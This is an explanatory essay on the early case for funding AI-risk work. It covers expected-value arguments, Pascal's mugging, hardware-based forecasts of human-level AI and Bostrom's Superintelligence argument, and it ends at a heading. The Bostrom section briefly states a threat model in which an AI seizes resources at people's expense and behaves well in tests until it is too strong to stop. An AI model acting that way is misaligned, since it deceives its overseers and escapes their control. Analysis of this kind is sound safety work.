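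"Accidents" meant unintended harm from a capable system pursuing a goal its programmers had specified badly. People might not notice the problem in testing if it appeared only in complicated real situations. Companies or countries racing to deploy AI might also skimp on precautions.

A globally catastrophic accident was the danger closest to Bostrom's book. Karnofsky's rough impression was that such an accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", partly because he expected people to take measures to prevent it. He also thought it was possible only with certain kinds of transformative AI. The people he consulted disagreed widely, and he said he could easily change his mind within a year.

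The remaining group covered harm from the widespread use of AI, above all job losses from automation and rising inequality. Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on these problems because Karnofsky expected them to develop gradually, giving people time to respond, and to do less damage than a global catastrophe. They were also somewhat less neglected.

He gave no probability for an accident or for misuse, but his reasoning does not need a high one. Suppose there was a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and, as an illustration, a 5% chance that it would then cause an accident that killed everyone. The combined chance would be 0.5%, which amounts to 37 million expected deaths among people alive in 2016. Open Philanthropy could therefore believe that a catastrophe was unlikely and that few problems were bigger.

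That also answers part of the complaint in *The Great AI Swindle* (Evans, 2015) that this century's other risks are more pressing and more probable. A less probable danger can deserve more attention if it would be much worse, or if fewer people are working on it. But Evans was right if another danger was more probable, just as bad and just as neglected.

### Unproven causes

In 2013, Peter Hurford, an effective altruist, argued against speculative causes. Hurford agreed that the far future mattered most and that people could influence it, but doubted that they could do so reliably.

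The evidence came from global health, where researchers can check their estimates. One published estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41. GiveWell then found five errors in the spreadsheet, and the corrected figure was $326.43. GiveWell had also estimated that VillageReach, once its top-rated charity, saved lives for less than $1,000 each, but after more investigation was no longer sure that it had saved any. Hurford thought estimates for speculative causes would be even worse because nobody could check them, so giving to such a cause was like buying a lottery ticket without knowing the odds. Hurford preferred proven health programmes and projects that would help donors learn which causes were best.

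A mistake as large as the one about deworming would raise the estimated cost of saving a life through AI work from $2.70 to about $260, still far below the $3,000 for GiveWell's charities. But Hurford also gave the example of mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis, where a single assumption about whether borrowers would default together could change the estimated risk by a factor of 160,000. An error that big would raise the cost to more than $400,000, far above the figure for GiveWell's charities.

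If future generations are counted, using Bostrom's lowest estimate of future lives, the cost per life would fall to about 30 cents, even allowing for the 160,000-fold error. But with so many lives at stake, a small chance of making things worse also matters as much as a small chance of making them better. Karnofsky thought the work could easily do harm, for example if publicity about the risks led to exaggerated news stories and then to bad regulation.

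### Pascal's mugging

An argument that still holds despite a 160,000-fold error may seem too good to be true. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist, had this worry after the Effective Altruism Global conference on a Google campus in California from 31 July to 2 August 2015. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) excerpts his article, which reached a wide audience.

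When Matthews questioned the focus on AI, he was often told that even an infinitesimal improvement in the odds of 10⁵² future people existing would save far more lives than any work on poverty. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes his reply that the same logic could defend just about anything. A stranger could claim to be a wizard who will save humanity for $10, and by this logic even a minuscule chance that the claim is true would justify paying.

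Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in return for a wallet. If the victim doubts the promise, the mugger raises the reward until its size outweighs the doubt. Someone who always maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet, which almost everyone thinks is absurd.

Beckstead's thesis describes a dying person who can buy a ticket for a good chance of one more year of life. A second ticket offers ten years with a very slightly lower chance, a third offers a hundred, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after thousands of them the person has exchanged a nearly certain benefit for a tiny chance of an unimaginably long life. To avoid that result, the person must at some point refuse ten times the reward for almost no extra risk, or have circular preferences. Beckstead found no solution, and recommended continuing to use the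 inconsistent principles with good taste.

Later philosophy has strengthened the argument from future generations without resolving the difficulty of how to treat a chance of one in a trillion trillion. *Astronomical Waste* was addressed mainly to utilitarians. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, claims that a much wider range of moral views supports giving priority to the far future, which helps answer the objection that only utilitarians need care.

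Most of the people working on AI risk did not think they were relying on such tiny chances. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", regarded the mugger's reasoning as a fallacy. In *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, Wiblin (2015) compared the chance of affecting the outcome to the chance that one vote decides an election, or that one more researcher brings forward a cure for malaria. 80,000 Hours estimated the danger itself at 1–10%, far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging.

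Matthews could answer that the true probability might be far lower. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) objected that critics cannot make a probability as small as they like, because an extremely small one is a very confident claim. This is a good reply to anyone who picks a tiny number just to make the argument fail. Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* went further and argued that people who were unsure should guess nearer to 50%. That goes too far, because people are unsure about thousands of imaginable disasters and cannot sensibly give each a probability near 50%.

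A better reply is that the chance of a catastrophe may be 5%, but any one donor's chance of preventing it is tiny. By 80,000 Hours' guesses, $10 million would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so a $1,000 donation would have about a 1 in 20 million chance.

People act on odds like one in 20 million all the time. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a road. Skipping it once adds only a few chances in a million of being hit, but if everyone always skipped it, many more people would die. Any worthwhile joint effort can look pointless when divided into small enough pieces, so it should be judged by whether the whole effort has a reasonable chance of working.

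Accident records show how much road safety work reduces risk, but in 2016 the estimate for AI depended on a guess that doubling the field's funding would remove 1% of the risk. If the right figure was 0.1%, the same donor had one chance in 200 million of preventing a catastrophe, which is still far more likely than the payoff in Pascal's mugging. If the research could not help at all, the donor had no chance, however many people might live in the future.

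## How was growth in computing power turned into a date?

The case for working on AI risk also depended on when dangerous AI might arrive. If it was ten years away, people needed to start at once, but later generations could probably do the work better if it was two centuries away. *Hardware extrapolation*, a well-known way to estimate the date, extends the trend in computing power until it reaches the level of a human brain. This is the Kurzweil-style argument that Todd remembers.

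Forecasters did it in three steps:

1. Estimate brain-equivalent computing power, the number of operations per second a computer would need to match what a brain does.
2. Measure price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and how long it takes to double.
3. Find the year when that sum will buy brain-equivalent computing power.

The third step uses a short formula:

**years to wait = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power affordable now)**

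Suppose a brain does 10¹⁶ operations per second and $1,000 buys a computer that does 10¹⁰. The computer is a million times slower than the brain, so the speed that $1,000 buys has to double about 20 times to match it (log₂ of 1,000,000 is about 20). If that speed doubles every 18 months, this takes about 30 years.

Forecasters disagreed about every number in the formula, including how much money to assume.

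### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the subject through robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the computers he used in the early 1970s were far too slow for even simple vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. Forty years later, forecasters were still arguing about whether AI was held back by computing power or by theory.

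In 1974 Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and estimated that a brain does about a trillion operations per second. The computers AI researchers used did about a million. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million chips. No such project followed, and by the mid-1980s he was asking when an ordinary laboratory could afford a computer as powerful as a brain.

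He also found a better way to measure the brain. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. Engineers had written programs that do the same for robots, so Moravec could compare the two directly. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

- The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points.
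- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.
- Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³, a tenth of his later figure. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That is sensible, but nobody knew whether a larger neuron does proportionally more computing.

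Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of the brain figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check adds little support for the figure, because a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

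Moravec charted the trend by plotting how much computing power $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards. After the Second World War, computers doubled in capacity every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be 12 months by the late 1990s. He chose $1,000 because he thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. The largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person.

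He concluded that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, and the formula gives the same result. By his account, an individual AI program had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, which was 1/200,000 of the power needed. Closing that gap takes 17.6 doublings, or 26 years at 18 months each, which gives 2024. The newer rate of one doubling every 12 months would give about 2016, so his forecast did not need the fastest growth to continue.

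In *Mind Children*, Moravec had forecast that a $10,000 machine would match the human brain's computing power by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he had raised his estimate of that power tenfold and cut the budget to $1,000, so the machine needed a hundred times more computing power per dollar. At 18 months per doubling, this should have added ten years to the forecast. The date hardly moved, because his newer data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than before.

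### Bostrom's high and low estimates

Bostrom made a similar forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), long before his book on superintelligence. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a low estimate of the brain's computing power and calculated a high one from the signals passing between neurons. He assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), and that each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, each containing about 5 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he wrote as 10¹⁷.

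He thought the true number could not be much higher than this, but might be much lower because the brain seems very redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. A computer might replace a group of a thousand neurons with something much simpler.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second:

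| | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if power doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate (10¹⁴) | 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| High estimate (10¹⁷) | about 17 | 2015 | 2024 |

The dates in the bottom row fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Most are earlier than Moravec's because they are for the best computer in the world. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have machines that powerful.

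The low estimate held only if researchers understood the brain well enough to simplify it. Moravec could write an efficient substitute for the retina because scientists understood what the retina does, but nobody understood most of the brain that well. Bostrom pointed out that if people could learn to simplify groups of neurons only by first building a whole artificial brain, the reduction in computing power would come too late to help them build it. Researchers would therefore need more computing power if they understood less about the brain.

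Bostrom thought Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, probably had little predictive value beyond about 15 years. Progress might well continue after 2012, but the law would be no reason to expect it. The 2024 date was 26 years away, so it relied on the trend for more than a decade past 2012.

In the paper's abstract, Bostrom promised "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century. He explained in a 2008 postscript that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately. He put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, so he did not treat the hardware date as a forecast of when AI would arrive.

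### How accelerating returns go beyond Moore's law

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was between Moravec's and Bostrom's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he predicted that personal computers would reach it by about 2020. He expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. He had made similar predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

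Kurzweil's theory of why computing power grows set him apart. Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who noted in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Kurzweil added that smaller transistors also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every two years. But Moore's law describes only one technology, and he expected it to end by 2019 at the latest, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide.

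His "law of accelerating returns" makes three larger claims.

First, the trend began before the integrated circuit. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers built across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits, but by then engineers had moved to the next. Kurzweil expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

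The second is that growth is speeding up. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

The third claim explains the other two by feedback. People use computers to design better computers, so the more powerful the machines are, the faster knowledge about making them grows. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts this into equations. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time:

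V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these mean that knowledge grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, so W and V both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then added the money spent on computing, N, which also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, and the growth rate now rises as well. He called the result double exponential growth, and fitted this curve to the twentieth-century data:

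**calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)**

On this curve the doubling time is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. The book used a lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶, but still gave 2023, because halving the target brings the date forward by only about a year.

The acceleration that Kurzweil emphasizes has only a small effect on this date. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 level, the curve would reach 10¹⁶ in 2026 instead of 2023. A slowdown to two years per doubling would have pushed the date back to 2044.

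Kurzweil also assumed that from 2000 onwards computers would mostly do the kind of calculation used in artificial neural networks, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than the ordinary kind. By his reckoning, this made his forecast date about six years earlier.

A century of data is good evidence that the trend was not specific to silicon chips. The equations are much weaker evidence that it would continue, because they assume that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which is close to what Kurzweil wanted to prove. Other assumptions give very different results. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its own square, it would become infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil showed this, but rejected the result because matter and energy seem to be finite.

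### Copying a whole brain, and the price in 2015

The estimates so far are for computers that do what the brain does in some simplified way. Whole brain emulation is more literal: scan a particular brain in detail and simulate its parts on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote a roadmap for this after a workshop in Oxford. The computing power depends on how much detail the simulation has to include. The workshop's participants thought three levels most plausible:

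- the timing of each neuron's electrical pulses, which takes 10¹⁸ operations per second
- the electrical behaviour of the different parts of each cell, which takes 10²²
- the chemistry inside the cells as well, which takes 10²⁵

Sandberg and Bostrom then asked when a project with $1 million could afford each level. Extending the trend for supercomputers gave 2019, 2033 and 2044, while extending the trend for ordinary computers gave 2042, 2068 and 2087. The two dates for the most detailed simulation are 43 years apart. The trends give different dates mostly because supercomputers improve faster. Between the first date and the last, their power doubles about every 13 months, compared with about every 23 months for ordinary computers.

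AI Impacts, a small research project on AI forecasting, compared the main estimates in 2015. On its blog, Grace (2015) asked what it would cost to rent each forecaster's version of a brain, using current hardware prices. The unit is FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, a standard measure of how fast computers do arithmetic. Grace also worked out when each would cost $100 an hour, the price of some skilled human labour, if prices fell tenfold every four years:

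| Estimate of the brain | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Emulation, electrical pulses | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Emulation, parts of cells | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Emulation, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

By Moravec's estimate, the hardware for a human-level mind was already cheaper than a human worker. Yet his own forecast was for the 2020s, and by 2009 he had pushed it back, writing that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

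The dates differ mainly because Moravec and Grace assumed different budgets. Moravec waited for a $1,000 machine, while Grace thought someone would build a human-level AI once the computer cost about $1 million. Grace has the better argument, because a human-level machine that cost $1,000 and worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, and employers would start buying long before the price fell that low. The higher budget brings the date forward by a bit over a decade.

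### How far a wrong guess moves the date

Grace's highest estimate of the brain is more than 300 billion times the lowest, but the dates in the table span only 46 years. The logarithm in the formula is responsible. Multiplying the brain estimate by ten always adds the same number of years, however large the estimate already is:

| Error in the brain estimate | Doublings | Delay if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 30 months |
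|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 1 million times | 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
| 300 billion times | 38 | 38 years | 57 years | 95 years |

Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of about a thousand, which is only ten doublings. Computing power would grow that much in 15 years if it doubled every 18 months, or in 25 years if it doubled every 30 months.

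Kurzweil used this to defend his dates, saying that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift them by only a few years. This is true on his curve. Simulating every neuron in detail might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶, and the curve reaches that level in 2031, about eight years later. The delay is short only because the curve is so steep by then. If computing power doubled every two years, the same thousandfold error would delay the date by 20 years.

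The date therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, because an error in it stretches the whole wait, whereas an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds a fixed delay. Bostrom's high estimate needed about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years at 12 months each, 26 years at 18 months and 43 years at 30 months. The date would be about 2015 with the shortest doubling time and about 2041 with the longest.

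The forecasts support each other less than they appear to. Almost any estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date in the twenty-first century if computers keep doubling in power every year or two. When forecasters with very different estimates arrive at dates within a few decades of each other, they agree mostly because they all assume that growth will continue.

Later work did not settle how much computing the brain does. An investigation for Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, drew on more than 30 experts and four methods. One was Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate.

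### Would enough hardware be enough?

All of these calculations estimate when a computer will be fast enough, but leave open how anyone will know what program to run on it. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In the Edge interview *The Singularity*, he said many observers accepted that the hardware would arrive within about 20 years, but that the software was more controversial.

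Grace described two extremes. In one, the brain uses simple methods, so once the hardware is cheap, someone who tries a bit will soon build a human-level AI. In the other, the brain uses clever methods nobody has discovered, and no realistic amount of hardware can make up for not knowing them. Grace thought the truth was probably somewhere in between, and that human-level AI was unusually likely to arrive around the time the hardware did.

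Forecasters suggested three ways to get from the hardware to the software.

**Copying the brain.** Kurzweil thought engineers could learn how the brain works by slicing and scanning a frozen one, and later by sending tiny robots through the blood vessels of a living one. He expected such robots by 2030 and thought scanning would improve at the same exponential rate as computing.

Bostrom thought researchers might need much less than a full scan. He thought they needed to know the brain's learning rules and starting structure, and could then let an artificial brain learn from cameras and microphones. Some experiments suggested that the starting structure might be simple. When scientists rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use the brain's visual area to read Braille.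 If one piece of the cortex can learn another's job, researchers may not have to discover a separate design for each.

These findings are a good reason to think the brain has some general method of learning, but they don't show how long it will take to find that method. Bostrom guessed it would take 15 years, until 2012, and called this "a wild guess". He had no evidence for this software date comparable to the decades of measurements used to estimate the hardware date.

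**Rerunning evolution.** No one had to understand human intelligence for evolution to produce it, so a computer might also produce it by generating many programs, keeping the best and varying them. In 1974 Moravec imagined evolving the algorithms on his giant computer as it grew.

Finding a working brain by simulated evolution would need far more computing power than running one brain. Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate brains at a time for a year each, and success takes 1,000 generations. That is a million years of brain-equivalent computing. Finishing it in one year would take a million times the computing power of a single brain. That adds 20 doublings, or 30 years if each doubling takes 18 months. Natural evolution involved far more creatures and generations, though a well-designed search could be much more efficient.

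Faster computers also make it easier for researchers to find better algorithms. Moravec argued that AI had improved at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. A 1-MIPS computer could follow a white line, 10 MIPS could track more complicated patches of an image, and 100 MIPS could follow a road. The first good programs for reading printed text appeared at about 10 MIPS and relied on rules written by people. At 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

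He also thought this explained AI's disappointing record. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly that of an insect. Funding had fallen and was shared among more research groups, so they bought ever cheaper machines. From 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines began to recognise speech and drive across the country.

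This argument is the most convincing of the three, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the brain first. Deep learning later fitted it well. Researchers trained their networks on graphics chips originally built for other purposes, and the learning methods and fast chips together did what neither could have done alone. But the argument supports only the claim that more computing power helps, and gives no reason to expect human-level AI exactly when a computer matches the brain's computing power.

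Moravec's own dates left time to develop the software. He expected home computers to have the hardware before 2030, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

### Allen's complexity brake

Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when machines far more intelligent than people would make technology change too fast for anyone to follow. Mark Greaves and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen attacked his argument in *Technology Review* in October 2011. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not so soon. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from both sides.

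Allen and Greaves first objected that the law of accelerating returns is a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a law of physics. They wrote that such claims "work until they don't".

Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which make the behaviour of a gas very predictable even though nobody can predict where one molecule will go. He argued that the overall price of computing has followed a smooth path, although nobody can predict which company or invention will succeed. He added that Allen was confusing one technology with the whole trend. Engineers stopped shrinking vacuum tubes, but by then they were working on transistors.

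The comparison is not very strong, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of enormous numbers of molecules, while the history of computing has only a handful of changes from one technology to the next. Four successful changes are a reason to expect a fifth, but with much less certainty than physicists have about how a gas behaves.

Allen and Greaves's main objection was about software. They argued that building a mind requires a scientific understanding of human thought, which was barely beginning. They also argued that a natural system gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, because their theories have to become more specialised and complicated. They called this the "complexity brake". *The Complexity Brake*, a blog post, quotes their contrast between a computer chip, which has billions of identical transistors, and the brain, where evolution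 and experience have shaped each structure individually. If they were right, faster computers might not help with the slowest part of the work, understanding human thought.

Kurzweil answered that the brain cannot be that complicated, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome contains tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. That is too little to specify each of the brain's about 100 trillion connections separately, so the brain must consist mostly of repeated patterns. Learning adds a great deal more information, but AI systems can learn too.

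The genome's short length is a good reply to the claim that scientists would have to understand every circuit in the brain one by one. It doesn't show that they will find the design soon, because a short design can still be hard to find. The genome also needs a living cell to read it and years of growth to produce an adult brain, so its length understates what an engineer would have to learn.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) broke Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. It listed three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Their argument required that none of the three succeed by 2045. AI Impacts concluded that Allen and Greaves gave too little evidence for their claim that progress was too slow, and that other experts disagreed.

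The complexity brake argument is weakest against the third route. A year after the exchange, a deep network transformed the ImageNet contest. Its designers needed a general way of learning, many labelled photographs and fast chips, but not a detailed theory of how people see. This showed that software could improve quickly while brain science moved slowly, though it did not prove that the same approach would lead to human-level AI.

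### Bees, brute force and better algorithms

Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2015 and 2016, wrote that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to seemed to expect software to be the main obstacle. As an example, he said that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that looks after itself outdoors, finds its own energy and works with others to build a home.

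Moravec's figures support the example. He allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and a honeybee has about a million neurons, so its brain is equivalent to about 1,000 MIPS. The best desktop computers reached that speed by the end of the 1990s.

The example shows that engineers can have enough computing power for years without knowing how to use it. But it is an imperfect test, because a robot bee also needs a tiny body, wings and a power supply, and far fewer people have tried to build one than would try to build a machine that could do most human jobs.

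Forecasters could add some years for developing the software, but Muehlhauser thought every such allowance he had seen was based on intuition. An honest forecast would therefore have to be much less precise than the hardware date it started from. If the software might take anywhere from zero to 50 years, it makes little difference whether the hardware arrives in 2023 or 2029.

Muehlhauser also pointed out that hardware and algorithms can substitute for each other. Deep Blue, for example, got by with crude algorithms because it had enough computing power. Its builders relied on its speed in searching through possible moves and did not try to make it think like a human player. So there may be no particular level of computing power at which human-level AI becomes possible. Researchers might need less than a brain's worth or much more, depending on how clever they are.

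Better algorithms can also shorten the wait. If price-performance doubles every 18 months and better algorithms halve the computing power needed every three years, hardware improves fourfold and algorithms twofold over three years. The combined gain is eightfold, or one doubling a year, so a thousandfold gap would take 10 years to close instead of 15. Muehlhauser saw no clear way to extrapolate algorithmic improvements, and forecasts based only on operations per second leave them out.

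The formula also leaves out the computing power needed to train the AI, an omission that works in the opposite direction. It compares a computer with an adult brain that has already learned what it knows. Moravec expected manufacturers to do the training on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, and then copy the results. By his figures, training would take a computer that does 10¹⁷ instructions per second, while a finished robot would need only 10¹⁴. A company could share the cost among millions of robots, but it would have to pay for the large computer before selling the first one.

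Grace reasoned that if people were sure computers had passed the brain's level without producing human-level AI, they could rule out the idea that hardware is all that matters, and might expect a longer wait. Bostrom had noted in 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, apparently without a dramatic breakthrough in general AI. But this was weak evidence, because the estimate might have been too low and, as Moravec had predicted, the owners of such machines mostly used them for other kinds of science.

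A long delay in finding the software would not necessarily make AI safer. In a post on when human-level AI might arrive, the Foresight Institute raised the possibility that someone would find the software only after the hardware had become cheap and plentiful, which is known as a hardware overhang. If the software came 15 years after the hardware, and computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months during that time, the money that would once have bought the hardware for one artificial mind would buy enough for about a thousand.

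## What did Bostrom's Superintelligence add?

Hardware extrapolation gives, at best, a date when computers will be fast enough for human-level AI. It leaves open what such machines would do and why anyone should fear them. Bostrom's book is mainly about those questions, and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will probably build superintelligent machines eventually, because several different routes lead there.
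2. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be quick, perhaps taking only days.
3. The first project to take that step might become powerful enough to decide the world's future.
4. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, including a worthless one.
5. Almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources, at people's expense if necessary.
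6. Tests might not reveal the danger, because a machine with a bad goal could behave well until it was too strong to stop.
7. So people have to work out how to control such a machine, or how to give it good goals, before they build one.

Few of these ideas were new. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote about the goals in step 5. Goertzel (2015), in an article also called *Superintelligence*, found nearly all of the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's writings. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, thought Bostrom had treated the subject more clearly and rigorously than anyone before him. Until then, it had mostly been discussed in conference papers, edited volumes and books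 by journalists.

### Five routes to superintelligence

Bostrom considers five routes to superintelligence: writing or training an AI, emulating a brain, improving biological brains, connecting brains to computers, and organising people into better networks. Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of a weekly online discussion of the book in 2014 and 2015, summarises his point that having several routes makes success more likely. If each had an independent 30% chance, for example, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83%. But the routes are not independent, since a shortage of fast computers would hold back several at once.

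Bostrom expected machines to reach higher levels of intelligence than improved people or organisations could. Each round of breeding or selecting people for intelligence takes a generation, and better organisation improves humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. People can also copy a program, edit it and give it more memory. These advantages of computers already existed in 2014, so they don't depend on any forecast.

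The human brain shows that intelligence is physically possible, just as birds showed that flight was. But Bostrom warned against concluding that engineers would soon match the brain. They had built aeroplanes, but they had not built anything that repairs itself as well as a living body does.

### How fast could a takeoff be?

Bostrom calls the period between human-level AI and superintelligence the *takeoff*. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments could try out different policies during a slow takeoff, whereas in a fast one everything would depend on earlier preparations. He thought a slow takeoff was improbable, and gave his reasons using this relation:

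**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gives no units for either, so any numbers are only an illustration. Suppose 1,000 researchers are working on a human-level AI, and doubling its original ability would take 10,000 researcher-years. Each year they improve it by 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or a tenth of its original ability. If the AI then takes over the research and does the work of 10,000 people, the rate rises to 10,000 ÷ 10,000, so its ability doubles in the first year even if it gets no better at research.

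Bostrom calls the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do the *crossover*. Beyond it, each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, so optimisation power keeps rising. If it rises in proportion to the AI's ability, the outcome depends on recalcitrance:

| When the AI's ability doubles, recalcitrance | Time for its ability to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|
| halves | about 1 year |
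| stays the same | 4.6 years |
| doubles | 99 years |

The relation is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything until someone estimates recalcitrance. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably be low at the critical moment, for several reasons. If a single missing insight had been holding the AI back, finding it might take the system from below human level to far above. A machine that reads quickly could absorb much of what people have written. Its owners could also buy more computers, and success would attract money and talent.

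Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, broke this argument into ten steps and did not think it held. She objected that developers would use every easy source of improvement before machines reached human level. If a machine could read very fast, for example, they would already have had it read most of the internet. Companies later did this with language models, training them on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could do most human jobs.

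She also doubted that the crossover would come soon. Google's engineers might spend only 0.5% of their time searching, so making the search engine 10% faster would save them just 0.05% of their time and hardly speed up the next improvement. This is good evidence that tools which do a small part of the work will speed up research only slightly, but weaker evidence about human-level AI, which could do most of the engineers' work.

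None of the rows in the table shows a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. For that, the project would need far more optimisation power, for example from 1,000 times as many copies of the AI. If progress kept pace with the number of copies, the 4.6 years in the middle row would shrink to about 40 hours. But a thousand times as many researchers seldom make progress a thousand times as fast. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that slower processes would soon delay even very fast thinkers. For example, an AI might have to wait a week for each experiment.

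The third step in the argument depends on the speed of takeoff. Bostrom says a project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead is big enough to dominate the world. A rival six months behind would still be competing in a ten-year takeoff, but would have lost in a week-long one.

### Goals, and why tests might not reveal them

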